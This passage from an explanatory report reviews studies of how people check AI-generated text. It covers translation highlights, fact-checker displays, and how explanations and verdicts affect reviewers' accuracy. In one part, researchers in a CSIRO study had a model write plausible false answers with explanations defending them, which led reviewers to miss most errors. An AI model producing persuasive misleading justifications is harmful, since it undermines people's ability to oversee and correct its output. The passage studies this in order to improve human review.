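*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these studies. In it, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English, 12 working into Italian and 12 into Dutch. The texts were 51 medical abstracts and sets of social media posts, about 6,800 words in total. The English appeared next to the translation, so the translators, unlike the officer, never had to look for the source.

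In each language, three translators worked in each of four conditions:

- No highlights.
- Human consensus. Three other translators had corrected the text beforehand, and the software highlighted whatever at least two of them had changed.
- Model uncertainty. The software ran the translation model ten times with random parts of it switched off, then highlighted words whose probability varied a lot between runs.
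- Trained detector. XCOMET, a model that had learned from errors marked by people in other translations, highlighted the words it judged to be wrong.

The consensus highlights stand in for a very good detector, better than any software now available. To make the groups comparable, Sarti and colleagues timed everyone on a warm-up task and gave each condition one fast, one average and one slow translator per language. Each of these groups has only three people, so one unusual translator can change its average considerably.

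### Did the highlights find errors or prompt edits?

Highlights had opposite effects in the two languages. The Italian group changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, depending on the kind of highlight. The Dutch group changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them.

When a translator changes a highlighted word, she may be fixing a real problem, or she may be changing the word only because it was highlighted. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues took the highlights from each condition and checked whether translators who had seen no highlights changed the same words. If they did, the highlight marked something that professionals consider worth changing. The difference between the two groups is an estimate of how much seeing the highlight affected the editing.

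The table shows the share of text that translators changed. The figures for text outside the highlights follow from ratios in the paper.

| Highlights | Marked text, highlights shown | Same text, no highlights shown | Other text, highlights shown | Same text, no highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, human consensus | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
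| Italian, trained detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, human consensus | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, trained detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

The highlights marked real problems. Translators working without highlights were more likely to change the words that would have been highlighted than the rest of the text, about three to six times as likely for Italian and about twice as likely for Dutch. For highlights placed at random, the ratio was about 1.2 or lower.

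The Italian translators who saw highlights changed about twice as much of the marked text as those who did not, so the highlights may have prompted roughly half of their edits there. But they also changed more of the unmarked text. Either the highlights made them more suspicious of the whole translation, or the three unaided Italian translators happened to edit very little.

The Dutch translators changed about as much of the marked text when the highlights were shown as when they were not. They changed between a third and almost half less of the unmarked text when the highlights were shown. The highlights may have made them read that text less carefully, as the prompts seem to have done to the film readers. The drop could also be harmless, because translators make many optional changes of style and the Dutch group may just have made fewer of them.

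Sarti and colleagues note that the difference between the languages was consistent across all their translators and suggest that cultural factors may play a part. Each condition had only three people, so this explanation is no more than a possibility. For a staff section, it is more useful to know that the same kind of highlight can lead one group to edit more and another to edit less.

### The errors that remained

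Counting errors is a better test than counting edits. Other professional translators marked the errors they found in 148 randomly chosen segments (each roughly a sentence) before and after editing. The table gives the number of major errors, averaged over the three translators in each condition.

| | Before editing | No highlights | Human consensus | Model uncertainty | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
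| Italian | 55 | 19 | 6 | 42 | 28 |
| Dutch | 39 | 24 | 32 | 18 | 30 |

No type of highlight gave better results than unhighlighted text in both languages. Uncertainty highlights gave the best result in Dutch but the worst in Italian, where the edited text had more than twice as many major errors as text edited without highlights. Consensus highlights worked very well in Italian but seemed to make the results worse in Dutch.

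Differences between individual translators could easily produce such a pattern. The error counts are also uncertain. After editing with uncertainty highlights, the Italian text had 24 major mistranslations on average, compared with 21 before editing. Either the translators introduced new mistakes, or the people counting errors did not always agree on what was major.

### Thirteen planted errors

Before the experiment, Sarti and colleagues planted the same 13 critical errors in the translations in both languages. They deleted a "no", swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and replaced one enzyme with another. These errors are closer to the officer's problem because each is plainly wrong and would mislead a reader.

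Translators without highlights corrected 44% of the serious mistakes, while those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%, depending on the kind of highlight. This is the study's best evidence that highlights can help people catch such mistakes.

The paper lists which errors each method marked, so readers can also see where the gain came from. The trained detector marked six errors in both languages and four in only one, and it missed three in both.

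| Planted errors | Number | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with the trained detector's highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in both languages | 6 | 61% | 78% |
| Marked in one language | 4 | 21% | 52% |
| Marked in neither | 3 | 39% | 36% |
| All | 13 | 44% | 60% |

The whole gain came from errors that the detector had marked in at least one language. For the three errors it missed entirely, translators with and without highlights did about equally well on average, but the results varied by error. One of the three was a phrase that did not belong in the text. All six translators without highlights removed it, but only three of the six who worked with the trained detector did. The translators with the detector did better on the other two errors. With so few translators, either difference could be due to chance.

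The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, but translators who saw them corrected only 60% of the errors. One error, planted in a medical abstract, changed "no significant differences" to "significant differences". Three of the six translators without highlights restored the "no", but only two of the six with uncertainty highlights did, even though the passage was marked and the English text was beside it.

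The earlier net-gain example assumed that the reviewer finds 80% of the flagged errors, but the translators here found 60%. One likely reason is that they left between 63% and 80% of the highlighted text unchanged and may have got used to passing over it. The officer might do better because she would open the source for each flagged claim instead of glancing at a coloured word.

The consensus highlights also show that people find such errors hard to see. About a third of the planted errors were left unmarked because at most one of the three translators who prepared the highlights had changed those passages.

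### Speed, and what the translators thought

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Speed depended much more on the individual translator, and those who were fast in the warm-up mostly stayed fast whatever highlighting they saw.

Sarti and colleagues also had everyone edit a few more texts without highlights afterwards, to compare each translator's work with and without them. Of those who had worked with highlights, two thirds were slower with them on medical texts, some taking twice as long, while two thirds were faster with them on social media posts, some by a factor of three. The researchers suggest that translators stop to look up a highlighted medical term but can fix an awkward phrase in a post in seconds. If so, flags on a staff summary would resemble the medical case, since a reviewer also has to look up a doubtful weight limit.

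The paper also says that highlights made the Italian translators significantly faster, but the coefficients of its statistical model do not clearly support this. An earlier study of English-to-German translation used simulated highlights. According to Sarti and colleagues, it concluded that detectors were not yet accurate enough to save translators time.

Most translators thought the highlights had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some ignored them and checked every sentence because they had noticed errors that were not highlighted. This is sensible when the highlights miss errors, but it removes any time saving.

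Even the consensus highlights got poor ratings, so better detectors alone may not make people like highlights. The ratings also conflict with the results on planted errors, where all three kinds of highlight seem to have helped. An office that surveyed its staff about a new check could therefore be misled about whether it works.

### Business researchers with marked-up ChatGPT text

A field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlights on reports rather than translations. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how Accenture research staff used ChatGPT-generated text to write two executive summaries of company profiles. The experiment had 140 participants (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). They had 70 hours to submit both summaries and could use any source, so this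 experiment is the most like staff work, though with far less time pressure.

Orange highlights marked statements that might be untrue. Blue marked things the prompt mentioned but the output left out. Purple marked text that matched the prompt, Accenture's databases or public sources, and was therefore probably right. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a control group saw none.

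The researchers produced these highlights with a combination of software and human judgement to imitate a tool that Accenture might build. The results therefore show what people do with fairly good highlights, not how well a real detector would perform.

People caught more errors with the highlights. The control group missed 31% more errors than the groups with highlights in the first task and 10% more in the second. These are relative figures, and the article does not give the underlying rates. In the first task, the control group could have missed about 52% of the errors compared with 40% for the other groups, or about 13% compared with 10%, which would be a much less important difference.

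The effect on omissions was larger and is easier to interpret:

| Condition | Omissions detected | Extra time, first task | Extra time, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 17% | – | – |
| Errors and omissions marked | 54% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Errors, omissions and probably correct text marked | 48% | 43% | 61% |

This tool could look for omissions because it compared the output with the prompt, a short list of what the writer wanted. A staff section could do something similar by listing what every summary must contain, such as closures, reopening dates and weight limits, and having software check for each item.

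People took much longer when the probably correct text was highlighted, and they did not find more omissions. The article does not explain why, but they may have felt obliged to read or confirm that text as well. For the officer, this is a reason to flag only doubtful claims.

The participants' final summaries stayed very close to ChatGPT's text, with similarity scores between 60% and 80%, although the researchers had told them to use as much or as little of it as they liked. Unnoticed errors in such a draft are likely to reach the finished report.

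In a survey afterwards, all three groups agreed about equally that they had become more aware of which errors to look for. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, reports a similar interpretation from Renée Gosline's side of the project at MIT. The survey does not establish this. Orange highlights can help people catch more errors without teaching them which errors to expect. In that case, their survey answers were accurate, and they would do no better once the highlights were gone.

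### Marking words that the model found improbable

The simplest highlights come directly from the model's token probabilities. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* tested them on 120 online workers who used GPT-3 to decide which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given its main number a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text.

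*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports that all groups did well on the first two car comparisons, which were easy. In the third, the model's first answer often contained a wrong measurement. Only 26% of the people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting and 58% of those who saw red and green.

The improvement came mostly from people asking follow-up questions. Among those whose first question covered the whole comparison, all 19 in the plain-text group received a wrong answer about the third pair, but only two asked a meaningful follow-up. In the groups with highlighted text, 15 of 31 did. The follow-ups took these groups some additional time, but they asked them less often when the answer was right, with only five of 24 people doing so for the second pair.

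This is a large effect for a signal that takes very little computation, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the third pair. The model therefore tended to assign low probabilities to its mistakes, and a second question usually produced the right figure. Asking again would not help with the consistent errors that Pawar and colleagues found. Even in this experiment, more than 40% of the people who saw marks still chose the wrong car.

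*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested highlighting with 30 programmers using an AI code-completion tool. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had assigned the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit led to faster work and more targeted changes, and the programmers preferred it.

A low-probability token in code is often correct, such as an unusual but suitable variable name. In the car experiment, the software coloured only measurements, where an improbable number is more likely to be wrong. This may explain the different results. An office using token probabilities could likewise limit the marks to names, dates and quantities.

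The translators' results complicate the case for highlights that predict edits. XCOMET was trained on people's judgements of errors, but its highlights matched the translators' edits no better than the uncertainty highlights did.

### Two interfaces without a test of reviewing

Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) built HILL, an interface that highlights possible fabrications in ChatGPT's answers. It sends each answer back to ChatGPT with instructions to act as an independent fact-checker, then marks the statements that ChatGPT classifies as wrong or subjective. It also shows sources and a confidence score.

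The researchers tested the detector on 128 questions. It flagged 24 of the 38 wrong answers (63%) and 28 of the 90 correct ones (31%). At the same rates, it would flag about 25 fabrications and 112 correct claims among the officer's 400 claims. A better check would catch almost as many fabrications with just over half as many flags.

Leiser and colleagues then asked 17 people to rate HILL and plain ChatGPT on a seven-point scale. People agreed much more strongly that HILL drew attention to possible fabrications (6.7 against 3.7), but they said they were less critical of statements that HILL presented as facts (3.8 against 5.1). HILL missed more than a third of the wrong answers, so its users may have become less critical of statements that deserved more suspicion. The researchers recognise this danger.

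The survey recorded opinions rather than behaviour. Five people also gave interviews after watching videos of the interface, and some said they would look at the highlighted statements first or recheck an answer with a low score. Nobody measured whether they would catch more or fewer errors. In an earlier round of testing, some of the nine testers mistook underlined text for links or typing errors.

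*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for lawyers. A deposition is a record of what a witness said under oath before a trial, and the nine in the dataset average about 3,760 lines. A language model first extracts single facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and then compares a summary with these facts.

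The prototype has two displays. In the first, a lawyer sees two summaries side by side. Facts that both contain are green, facts that only one contains are blue or yellow, and facts that both omit appear in a separate list. Since the facts come from the transcript, a fabricated sentence should match none of them and stay uncoloured. A reader used to highlights that mean doubt could easily assume the uncoloured text is safe. The second display is for correcting a single summary. It marks statements that have weak support or inaccurate citations and suggests what to add or check.

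Farzi and colleagues report no test with lawyers. They cite a 2021 study in which showing legal editors the relevant source text increased their trust and shortened their editing time. Neither result shows that the editors found more errors, and both could also be signs of over-reliance.

### Did people miss more of the unmarked errors?

*QE4PE* is the only one of these studies with published results for errors that a detector left unmarked, and it has far too few of them. The trained detector left three planted errors unmarked in both languages. Six translators saw each error in each condition, giving 18 chances to correct an error with the detector's highlights and 18 without any. The correction rates were 36% with highlights and 39% without. The margin of error on this three-point difference is more than 30 points in either direction, so highlights could have greatly lowered or raised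 the correction rate. The real margin is even wider, because the 18 chances involve the same few people and the same three errors.

The fall in Dutch edits outside the highlights is based on much more text, but it is unclear how many of the missing edits would have corrected errors. The count of remaining errors does not make this clear either, because the Dutch groups left more major errors than unaided translators with two kinds of highlight and fewer with the third.

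The MIT and Accenture experiment could have provided a better answer. Its designers included errors without highlights to see whether people would find them. If the three groups were about equal in size and each of the two tasks contained just one such error, each group would have had more than 90 chances to catch one. But the article combines these errors with the highlighted ones in its results, so it remains possible that the highlights helped people catch the marked errors and made them miss more of the others.

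In the car experiment, the researchers made sure the model's mistakes had low probabilities. They did not report separate results for people who saw a wrong figure without a red mark, or with a green one. A green mark on a wrong figure could do more harm than no mark, because it signals that the figure is safe.

A trial would not have to be very large to detect such a loss. The earlier example assumed that the officer finds 45% of the fabrications without flags and 20% of the unflagged ones when other claims carry flags. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that steep, a trial needs about 50 opportunities to catch an unflagged error in each group. Ten reviewers with flags and ten without would provide them if each reviewed summaries containing a total of five errors that the check had missed. In practice, the trial would need somewhat more opportunities, because some reviewers are more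 careful than others and some errors are easier to see. Detecting a smaller fall, from 45% to 35%, would take about 370 opportunities in each group.

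## What the reviewer is shown with a doubtful claim

A flag or highlight shows the reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the claim is false. The software can help by showing a passage from the source, a model's explanation, a verdict, a confidence score or another model's answer next to the claim. In experiments, the choice of display affected how fast people worked and how many wrong claims they accepted.

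### Sending the least certain sentences to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and tested when people should take over from it. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users. Three trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

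The fact-checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict on the sentence. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. Self-consistency checks use the same signal, but they sample new drafts rather than verdicts on a finished sentence.

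For the 280 sentences (15%) where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the team replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of several online workers.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People only | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people for the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw search results and quoted evidence for the 280 | 91.3% |

The paper's appendix gives an accuracy of 84.7% for people only, which is still below the AI's figure. The combination worked because people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences it was unsure about. The majority answer from unaided people was right on 71.3% of these, compared with only 60.5% for the AI.

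The team chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new text. The human verdicts also came from several people per sentence, whereas the officer works alone. In the run that produced the 91.3%, the majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, but individual raters were right on only 75.1%. With one rater per sentence, combined accuracy would have been about 89.8%.

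### Errors that nobody reviewed

At 87.7% accuracy, the AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts. About 111 were on the 280 sentences that went to people, and the other 125 or so were on the 1,638 sentences for which the combined system accepted the AI's verdict.

Low confidence flagged 47% of the wrong verdicts (111 of 236), with a false-positive rate of 10% (169 of 1,682) and a precision of 40%. The officer's invented check has the same false-positive rate and precision but finds 60% of the errors.

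Unaided reviewers left about 80 wrong verdicts among the 280 sentences, and reviewers with evidence left about 43. Better help for reviewers could not correct the other 125 errors, which were in the part nobody reviewed. These made up roughly three quarters of the errors that remained when reviewers had evidence. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences correctly, combined accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

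Some of the 125 errors were probably correct sentences that the AI had marked as inaccurate, but Jain and colleagues do not say how many. An office using such a fact-checker for triage would send its reviewer every sentence marked inaccurate, however confident the verdict, so she could correct these mistakes. She would not see fabrications that the AI had confidently marked as accurate unless she also checked a random sample of unflagged sentences.

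### Evidence, reasons and verdicts

The DeepMind team then compared nine displays meant to help people with the low-confidence sentences. The displays showed different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, and the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. A separate group of online workers, about 72 on average, used each display, and another group had no help.

The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures.

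| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they tended to follow them. They gained about 15 percentage points over unaided people where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. With only the search results and quotations, they gained eight points where the AI was right and lost nothing where it was wrong. One likely reason is that a person who sees only a useful quotation can draw the right conclusion from it even when the AI that found it drew the wrong one.

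Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%). The quotations had to match the web pages word for word, and the software checked that they did. A display for the officer could likewise copy passages from the source report instead of having a model paraphrase them.

Showing a verdict with its confidence also lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong. This resembles showing the officer how often sampled answers agree. All 280 sentences had a confidence of 62% or less, and the software included instructions for reading the score, but people still relied too much on the verdict. A low score next to a verdict is therefore a weak safeguard. When people saw the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, the loss in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

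Warnings did not solve the problem either. The instructions told participants that the AI could make mistakes, and the display warned that its information could be misleading. In a further test, the team offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and people who saw reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

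The evidence that verdicts can mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The drop in accuracy from showing reasoning and verdicts was far too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it appeared again when people could earn the bonus. The gain in accuracy from quotations was significant at p = 0.023, but the team compared nine displays against no help, and one result of that size could occur by chance among so many comparisons. Among people who could earn the bonus, those shown quotations were right on 72.4% of sentences and those without help on 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

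People were also slower with every display than with no help. They were slowest with search results alone, and quotations also slowed them considerably, possibly because they opened the linked pages. The officer would be opening her source anyway, so a well-chosen quotation could save her time.

### Explanations written to defend an answer

A study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is closer to her task because the participants compared AI answers with a supplied document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online and asked each to check 15 answers about three news articles on endangered animals. The answers covered details such as where the research took place and what it found. On average, 30% were wrong, because the researchers had instructed a model to write plausible false answers.

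Each person used one of three displays, with 54 people per display. Some had the full article as a searchable PDF. Others saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The rest saw an explanation by a language model and could not open the article.

The researchers prompted the model to explain why the answer was appropriate, even when the answer was false. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Sometimes the model ignored its instruction and explained why a false answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations.

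The paper shows the detection rates only in a chart, so the rates below are calculated from its numbers for overall accuracy and for the share of answers that people accepted.

| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 91% | 85.7% | 46 s |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 84% | 83.1% | 33 s |
| Model's explanation | 41% | 98% | 80.8% | 25 s |

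Overall accuracy differed by less than five points, which was not statistically significant, but the number of errors people caught differed greatly. People with an explanation accepted nearly every answer, which works fairly well when 70% of the answers are correct. A staff section that measured only overall accuracy could choose the explanation because it was fastest, and its reviewers would then miss more than half of the errors.

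The participants gave no sign of noticing, as their average confidence in their judgements was almost the same with all three displays. People shown explanations did not trust the supporting information more than the other groups did, but they rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people shown the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more answers, concluded from this that the AI was accurate, and then checked less carefully.

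If these rates applied to the officer's summaries, a useful check could become harmful. In the earlier example, she found 18 of the 40 fabrications without flags and about 22 with them, including 80% of the flagged ones. If explanations lowered that 80% to 41%, she would find only 13, five fewer than with no check. With paragraphs from the source instead, she would find about 23.

But people who saw those paragraphs also rejected 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for people who saw the full article. At those rates, the officer would wrongly reject about six of the 36 correct claims that her check flags, instead of three. She could avoid some of these mistakes by opening the full report before changing a claim.

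Whether a few paragraphs are enough depends on the claim. For short answers such as a location, accuracy was about the same with all three displays. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations and somewhat more accurate than people with paragraphs, though the second difference could be due to chance. People with paragraphs accepted fewer of these longer answers, perhaps because they rejected what the paragraphs did not fully confirm. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs a further test. If it holds up, it may be better to show the officer a passage for a weight limit and the whole report for a statement such as "The brigade is probably short of fuel."

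The size of the harm is specific to an explainer told to defend the answer. One told to look for errors would probably mislead people less often. But an officer who asks the drafting model why it wrote 30 tonnes makes much the same request as the researchers did, and she may mistake the reply for a check of the figure.

### How often an explanation has to be right

In an earlier experiment, the explanation could contradict the claim. For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), a different team from the developers of FaithLens, gave 80 online workers 20 claims each. Half of the claims were true, and all were written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Others saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT used the same passages to explain whether the claim was true.

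Accuracy rose from 59% to 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. The results look different when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. The table splits them this way for every group, including those who never saw the verdict.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
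|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT judged a claim wrongly, people who saw its explanation did worse than if they had guessed. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted it. People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that confirmed it.

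Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve the problem. People shown both spent as long as people shown only the passages, so they probably read the passages, but they were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT had judged wrongly, compared with 54% for people shown only the passages. Each group had only 16 people, and this difference could be due to chance. Even so, an office should not assume that a link to the source cancels the effect of a persuasive explanation beside it.

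These figures give a rough break-even point. Compared with passages, an explanation gained eight points when it was right and lost 19 when it was wrong. If q is the share of explanations that are right, explanations give higher accuracy only if

8q > 19(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 70%. In the DeepMind study, the same calculation for the display with reasoning and verdicts, compared with quotations alone, gives about 74%. The agreement between such different groups of people and models may be partly luck, but it suggests that an explainer has to be right on well over half of the claims before its opinion is worth showing.

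An explainer that meets that standard on a whole document may still fail it on the flagged claims. DeepMind's AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it was confident about and 60.5% of the rest. If the same model flags claims and explains them, the officer will see its explanations mostly where they are least reliable. A model that only finds passages for her avoids much of this problem.

Jain and colleagues found some support for this on sentences with higher confidence, where some of the fuller displays did better than quotations. On those sentences, however, the AI's own verdicts were more accurate than people's verdicts with any of the displays. The team also found that switching between displays according to confidence was no better than using a single display throughout.

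### Two answers that disagree

The officer may also see a disagreement directly, for example if one model gives a limit of 30 tonnes and another gives 20. Showing both answers avoids endorsing either, but it may make her doubt the draft without helping her judge it.

The last row of the table shows the results of one test of this. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT write one paragraph arguing that a claim was true and another arguing that it was false, and showed people both. Compared with showing a single explanation, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. Since single explanations were right on 78% of the claims, overall accuracy with both sides would be about 69%, below the 73% for passages.

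One false claim in the experiment was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The paragraph defending the claim repeated that he ranked third, and the paragraph attacking it gave his true rank, fifth. A reader with only these two paragraphs could not tell which figure was right. About 42% of the reasons people gave for their decisions were about which side was more convincing, and a fabricated figure can be as convincing as a true one. Another 27% were that both paragraphs supported the same answer, which was a useful clue because it happened when ChatGPT failed to argue for the wrong side.

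The DeepMind study included a similar display, called a debate. People saw two full outputs of the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They were right on 64.9% of sentences, compared with 67.3% for people with no help, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate did not measurably help where the AI was right or hurt where it was wrong, so people may have ignored it. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the team had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

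In both experiments, opposing arguments helped people avoid following a wrong verdict, but also took away much of the benefit of a right one. People shown these arguments did no better in either experiment than people shown the underlying evidence. These results suggest that raw disagreement increases people's doubt more than their accuracy.

Disagreement could be more useful to the officer than it was in the experiments, because two independent models disagree only on some claims. The researchers had a single model argue both sides of every claim, so the existence of an opposing argument gave people no information. Neither experiment showed people answers from independent models. A cautious design would show the officer both figures alongside the passage that gives the weight limit.

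### Search results, supplied or self-made

Evidence can help people find fabrications, but they may still rate many of them as fairly accurate. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate language models' answers to general questions. Each person saw three genuine answers, three with a minor fabrication and three with a major one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and the third ran a search themselves.

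The table gives the average accuracy ratings, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| What people had | Genuine answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of fabricated answers, but only people who searched for themselves also gave genuine answers higher ratings. About 91% of the results pages in both groups contained a correct answer, so the quality of the results does not explain this difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to accept confirmation when the AI supplies it than when they find it themselves.

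If this holds for staff work, letting the officer search the source herself would help her clear correct claims, which make up more than half of those her check flags. Her search might also turn up newer reports that the software missed. But searching takes more effort, and the people who searched for themselves were no better at rating fabrications.

Minor fabrications still got an average rating of about 3.4, above the midpoint of the scale, even though the correct answer was usually on the screen. These were small changes to otherwise plausible answers, like a wrong weight limit in a sound summary. The study recorded only ratings, so it does not show how many of these answers people would have corrected.

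People who had search results also rated the language model lower overall, about 3.3 compared with 3.6 for those who saw only answers. Their rating may have been fairer, because they had more evidence of the model's mistakes.

### The same displays after practice

A display that helps new reviewers can stop helping once they gain experience. Jain and colleagues ran a third round of tests with the same pool of online workers, many of whom had by then practised on this and other fact-checking tasks. The accuracy of unaided individuals rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, and from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1% on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

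Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The combined results for all 1,918 sentences, using majority votes, follow the same order.

| Help for practised people on the 280 | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
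| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

All four figures are still above the 87.7% for the AI alone, so sending the least certain sentences to people remained worthwhile, but the value of helping those people changed. This resembles the pattern in mammography, where the most skilled film readers lost the most from computer prompts.

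Practice may account for about half of the two-point gain seen when people were shown evidence. Unaided people reached 89.3% in the first round, while people shown evidence reached 91.3% in a later run that was open to earlier participants. In the third round, practised people reached 90.3% without help. The share due to practice is uncertain because the number of ratings per sentence also differed between the rounds.

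The improvement may not be due to skill alone. The rounds used the same set of sentences, so some people may have seen a sentence before, and weaker raters may have dropped out. An office has a similar problem when it tests a display on staff in their first week. It should test again after a few months, on new material, with some staff working without the display.

### A full report for experienced reviewers

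The most favourable result for showing people an AI's conclusions comes from the review of scientific papers. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts a paper's claims and checks them against other publications, the paper's own derivations and sometimes its code. Its report labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and cites specific evidence for the label. If the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, the report lists both and labels the claim as questioned.

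In the test, ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers. Each paper had three reviews by different students: one written without help, one with a report from the general-purpose AI agent Codex, and one with a FactReview report. The researchers counted how many problems from a reference list each review identified.

| Help for the reviewer | Problems found per paper | Time per paper |
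|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 minutes |
| Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 minutes |
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 minutes |

With FactReview, the students found two thirds more problems in about a quarter of the time. The times include reading the report and checking its evidence, but not the time the software took to produce the report.

These results seem to conflict with the DeepMind findings, in which verdicts did not raise accuracy. The difficulty of the task may be part of the explanation. Without help, the students had to find the problems themselves in a long technical paper, and in a separate exercise they labelled as unverified more than half of the claims they had extracted. DeepMind's raters had to judge only one sentence, which was difficult for the AI. A list of specific suspected errors, with page references, may help more when a reviewer would otherwise not find the right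 place. The officer's job involves some of both tasks, finding problems and judging difficult claims.

The counting method also favours this kind of help. A student who copied every problem from the report without checking it would be quick and would score well whenever the report was right. The comparison gives no figure for wrong criticisms that assisted students included in their reviews. In a separate test, people examined findings that human reviewers had not made and accepted 84.6% of FactReview's and 72.9% of Codex's. They rejected or could not confirm the other 15% or so of FactReview's findings after examining the evidence, so a reviewer who did not examine it would probably pass on some false criticisms.

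The comparison also does not show whether the students overlooked problems in claims that the report had labelled as supported. In the main evaluation of 300 papers, FactReview gave that label to 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims, compared with 15.3% for Codex. A reviewer may be especially unlikely to recheck these claims.

FactReview's developers ran the test themselves, and the reference list started with claims that their software had extracted. Annotators checked these claims against the papers and added missing ones. The people who matched the students' findings to the list did not know which help each student had received. The list may still overrepresent problems that FactReview tends to notice.
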